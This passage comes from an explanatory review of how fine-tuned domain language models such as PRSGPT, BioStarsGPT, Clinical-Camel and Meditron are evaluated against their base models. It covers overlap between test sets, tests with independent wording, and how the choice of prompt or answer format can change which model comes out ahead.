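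BioStarsGPT kept both question-answer pairs from the same forum post in the same set, which prevents the most obvious overlap between sets. None of its answers matched the reference exactly, and its gains were much smaller than PRSGPT's. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Qwen was trained for only four passes over the forum data and 37 over the PRSGPT data. But extra passes can't teach a model the exact wording of answers that its training data doesn't contain.

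A test with independent wording would avoid this problem. Muneeb and Ascher built one for PRSGPT from a table in a published review, with 176 questions about the properties of 16 tools, such as their statistical assumptions and programming languages. PRSGPT answered 61.9% correctly, Gemini 61.4% and Claude 71.6%. The study gives no score for Qwen before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from this test how much fine-tuning helped. A 142-question test of BioStarsGPT has the same limitation. Gemini rated 59% of its answers conceptually sound but in need of technical refinement, and the rest incorrect or irrelevant.

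PRSGPT sometimes confused tools with similar names, such as LDpred and LDpred2, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that new facts interfere with facts about similarly named subjects. It also struggled to compare tools, for example by their input formats. Its training pairs mostly covered one tool at a time, so a comparison required it to combine facts from separate pairs.

### Medical models with the best prompt for each

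A specialised model can look better than the original simply because the researchers chose a prompt that suits it. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested this by comparing seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. Most of the medical models had continued pretraining on research papers, so the comparison is more about training on scientific text in general than about question-answer pairs.

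Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt separately for each model and each test. They tried 11 layouts, and also ten sets of examples when the prompt included three worked examples. They kept the prompt that worked best on validation questions. They counted a medical model as better only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay above zero.

Without worked examples, the medical models were better in 9.4% of the comparisons. That figure rose to 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any higher score as a win, so the choice of method can reverse the conclusion. With three worked examples and the stricter method, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost 38.2%. A medical model may have improved modestly and still tied, because many of the tests were too small to detect such a gain.

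*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), which extends an earlier study, shows that the prompt format can favor either the adapted model or the original. Clinical-Camel-70B is Llama 2 70B trained further on general conversations, 20,000 medical papers and some exam questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, it beat the original model on three of 11 tests of medical knowledge and lost on one. With three examples, it beat the original on none and lost on four. The examples seem to have given the original model much of what it had lacked, which suggests that Clinical-Camel's advantage came largely from learning how to answer the questions.

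Meditron-70B showed a gain over Llama 2 70B only when the answer format was restricted. When it wrote its answers freely, it beat Llama 2 70B on none of 13 tests and lost on five. When Jeong and colleagues restricted both models to the answer letters, which rules out parse failures, it won on four and lost on three. Clinical-Camel and another medical model did worse with this restriction, so the restriction doesn't favour medical models in general.

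The extended study also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical models then scored an average of 1.6 points higher than the originals on tests of medical knowledge, but showed no overall advantage on questions about real clinical notes.

Unfamiliarity with the test format can't easily explain the remaining 1.6 points. They may be knowledge gain or access gain, because common pretraining datasets include many of the same medical papers, so the original models had probably already trained on them.
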